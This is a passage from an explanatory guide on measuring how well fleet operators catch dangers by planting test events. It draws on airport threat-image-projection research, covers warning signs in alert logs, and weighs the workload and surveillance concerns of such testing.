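Comparing two schemes takes more dangers than testing one. In the earlier example, operators handled 57% of dangers under the sensitive setting and 72% under the strict one. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the team would need about 160 dangers under each setting. At five planted dangers a day, that would take 32 working days per setting. Including real dangers can shorten the test, because each operator meets about six per shift. But the team can count them only if it also finds the ones everybody missed, for instance by reviewing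 recordings.

### What airports have learned from planted items

Many airports test screeners with threat image projection, in which software inserts a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues put the usual rate at 1–4% of bags. When a screener reports a threat, the system immediately shows whether the threat was a test.

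Buser and colleagues analysed 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. Screeners who caught more of these images also did better in covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Planted images therefore measure a relevant skill. But screeners found 79% of the covert-test items and a larger share of the planted images, so scores on planted images overstate how well screeners would detect real threats.

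One likely reason is that some planted images look artificial. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated a sample of 600 images and judged that 34% had visual flaws or showed an unrealistic scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Screeners might learn to look for the flaws instead of weapons. They may also recognise images they have seen before, which could partly explain why scores at the airport in Buser's study rose over the four years. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easiest images when the average score approaches 90%.

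A fleet team could avoid some flaws by replaying real incidents instead of adding a fake pedestrian to live video, and could stop using each incident after a few tests. It could also occasionally place a real obstacle in a closed yard, like the airports' covert tests.

Planted events in live work need safeguards. The software must intercept the operator's command before it reaches a real vehicle and reveal the test at that moment. Similarly, Evans and colleagues told a radiologist about a planted case only if the radiologist tried to file an abnormal report. The software should also cancel a planted event when an urgent real alert arrives. Screeners may wrongly assume a bag is safe once the system indicates that it contains no planted image, so a fleet operator should look at the real scene again after a test.

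Planting dangers can improve detection. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students search for a rare letter T among Ls. Students found more of the real targets when the task included extra test pictures, each containing a T. In a second experiment with two kinds of target, detection improved mainly for the kind that appeared more often in the test pictures. Planting only pedestrians may therefore improve a fleet operator's detection of pedestrians and little else. Good test results may also fade if the team stops planting dangers.

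Planting many test alerts has drawbacks. Chen and Howe raised the share of pictures with a target from 4% to 44%, and compared this with having two people check each picture. People found more of the targets, but apparently also raised more false alarms. In the first experiment, they took 23 seconds instead of 13.5 to decide that a picture contained no target. A fleet operator who took that much longer over each harmless alert would have less time for the real ones.

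Test results need to be used as well as collected. GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, reported in 2016 that some American airports had not sent their planted-image results to the national database, partly because of incompatible software. Officials also told GAO that they did not systematically analyse test results for national trends.

### Warning signs in daily use

A test covers only a few weeks, so it may miss the effects of aging sensors, changed routes and operators' new habits. Once the scheme is in use, the log should record more than an alert audit needs: when the operator opened and acknowledged each alert, whether the danger was real, how long each mute lasted, and which tasks the alerts interrupted.

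Nobody appears to have set general limits for these signs in vehicle fleets, so a team should compare its figures with those from its first weeks after an alert audit.

| Warning sign | Likely cause | First correction |
|---|---|---|
| Operators acknowledge alerts faster than anyone could check them | One type of alert is almost always false | Improve that type's precision, or show the evidence within the alert |
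| Muted time rises from week to week | A fault that nobody has repaired keeps triggering an alert | Repair or retune the source |
| Nobody acts on a type of alert | It needs no action, or it goes to the wrong person | Check a sample for ignored dangers, then delete, merge or redirect the alert |
| Someone finds a danger without an alert | The detector missed it, or a mute or breakdown blocked the alert | Trace the event from sensor to screen and correct the step that failed |
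| Errors cluster after interruptions | Alerts arrive in the middle of procedures | Delay alerts that can wait, and mark the last completed step |
| Operators catch fewer planted dangers | The workload has grown, or precision has fallen | Compare the shifts with misses to the others, then cut load or needless alerts |

An operator who acknowledges an alert quickly may have dismissed it without checking, or may already have been watching that vehicle. Planted dangers help to distinguish the two. If operators who acknowledge quickly also catch the planted dangers, the team has little to correct. If they miss them, improving the alert is a better first step than locking the "acknowledge" button for a few seconds. Chen and Howe cite evidence that a forced delay reduces misses in simple searches, but that longer search times do not help in difficult ones.

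Some errors will follow interruptions by chance. In the invented fleet, an alert arrives about every four minutes, so roughly a quarter of all errors would occur in the minute after an alert even if alerts did no harm. The team should look for a share well above that.

Dangers that raised no alert are the most serious sign and the hardest to find. Random checks of silent events would rarely find them. The invented fleet's detector misses an average of 0.3 dangers per shift, among nearly 5,900 silent events, so a reviewer who checked 100 of those events would have about a 0.5% chance of finding one. The reviewer would do better to check events that scored just below the threshold, sudden braking, complaints from the public and dangers that operators noticed themselves.

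### Checking the alert channel

If alerts stop arriving, most of the signs in the table improve, because there are no alerts to ignore, acknowledge too quickly or interrupt a task. The automatic test fault therefore needs its own log, and a failed test should alert both the operators and the technicians at once. The server failures before the 2003 blackout paged only the technicians.

The interval between tests limits how long a breakdown can stay hidden. The invented fleet meets one real danger per operator every 80 minutes on average. A breakdown that went unnoticed for 80 minutes would hide about one danger from each operator, while testing every minute would cut that to about one danger per operator in every 80 breakdowns. When a test fails, operators should start checking vehicles directly, beginning with those in the riskiest places, and the fleet can slow down until the alerts return.

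Software can confirm that an alert reached the display, but not that a person could hear it. Operators should therefore play each alert sound at the start of each shift and check that they can hear it over the noise of the room. The team should also repeat the full test after every software update or threshold change, including the alerts it did not mean to change.

### The objection about load and surveillance

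Planting one danger per shift adds little work for operators. It would raise the invented fleet's alerts from 126 to 127, and the extra alert would take two and a half minutes, or about 0.5% of an eight-hour shift. Operators may still object because they already have too many alerts, and the objection would be sound if dangers were planted on the scale of Chen and Howe's experiment.

The complaint about surveillance is harder to answer, because airports do use planted images to judge individual screeners. Buser and colleagues report that the European Union requires extra training for screeners who score below a threshold, and that some airports reward or penalise screeners for their scores. Operators who expect penalties have a reason to warn each other about tests, or to delay an acknowledgement so that it looks careful. Close observation during a trial can also make a design look better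 than it is. Becker and colleagues cite an experiment in which filming people improved their detection overall but did not reduce the extra misses when targets were rare.

Individual operators are also hard to grade reliably, because each sees few planted dangers. For decisions that affect one person, such as compulsory retraining, Buser and colleagues recommend scores in which at least 80% of the variation between people reflects real differences rather than chance. Reaching that level took 159 to 324 planted images per screener, depending on the half-year. A fleet operator who gets one planted danger per shift would need most of a year to reach even the lower figure, and by then the scheme would probably have changed. Planting more would speed this up, but would make dangers less rare and the test less realistic.

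A fair arrangement is to tell operators that they will be tested but not when, show them their own results, and give managers only the team's totals. The radiologists in Evans's study had agreed to take part, and none reported recognising a planted case, so consent need not spoil a test. Operators should also help decide which parts of the log the team keeps and for how long.

This does not remove the concern entirely. In a team of three, colleagues can often guess whose miss lowered the total. After a serious accident, investigators will need the full record of what each operator saw and did, so managers cannot promise that nobody will look at it. But they can agree in advance who may open individual records and for what purpose, and log each time someone opens one.
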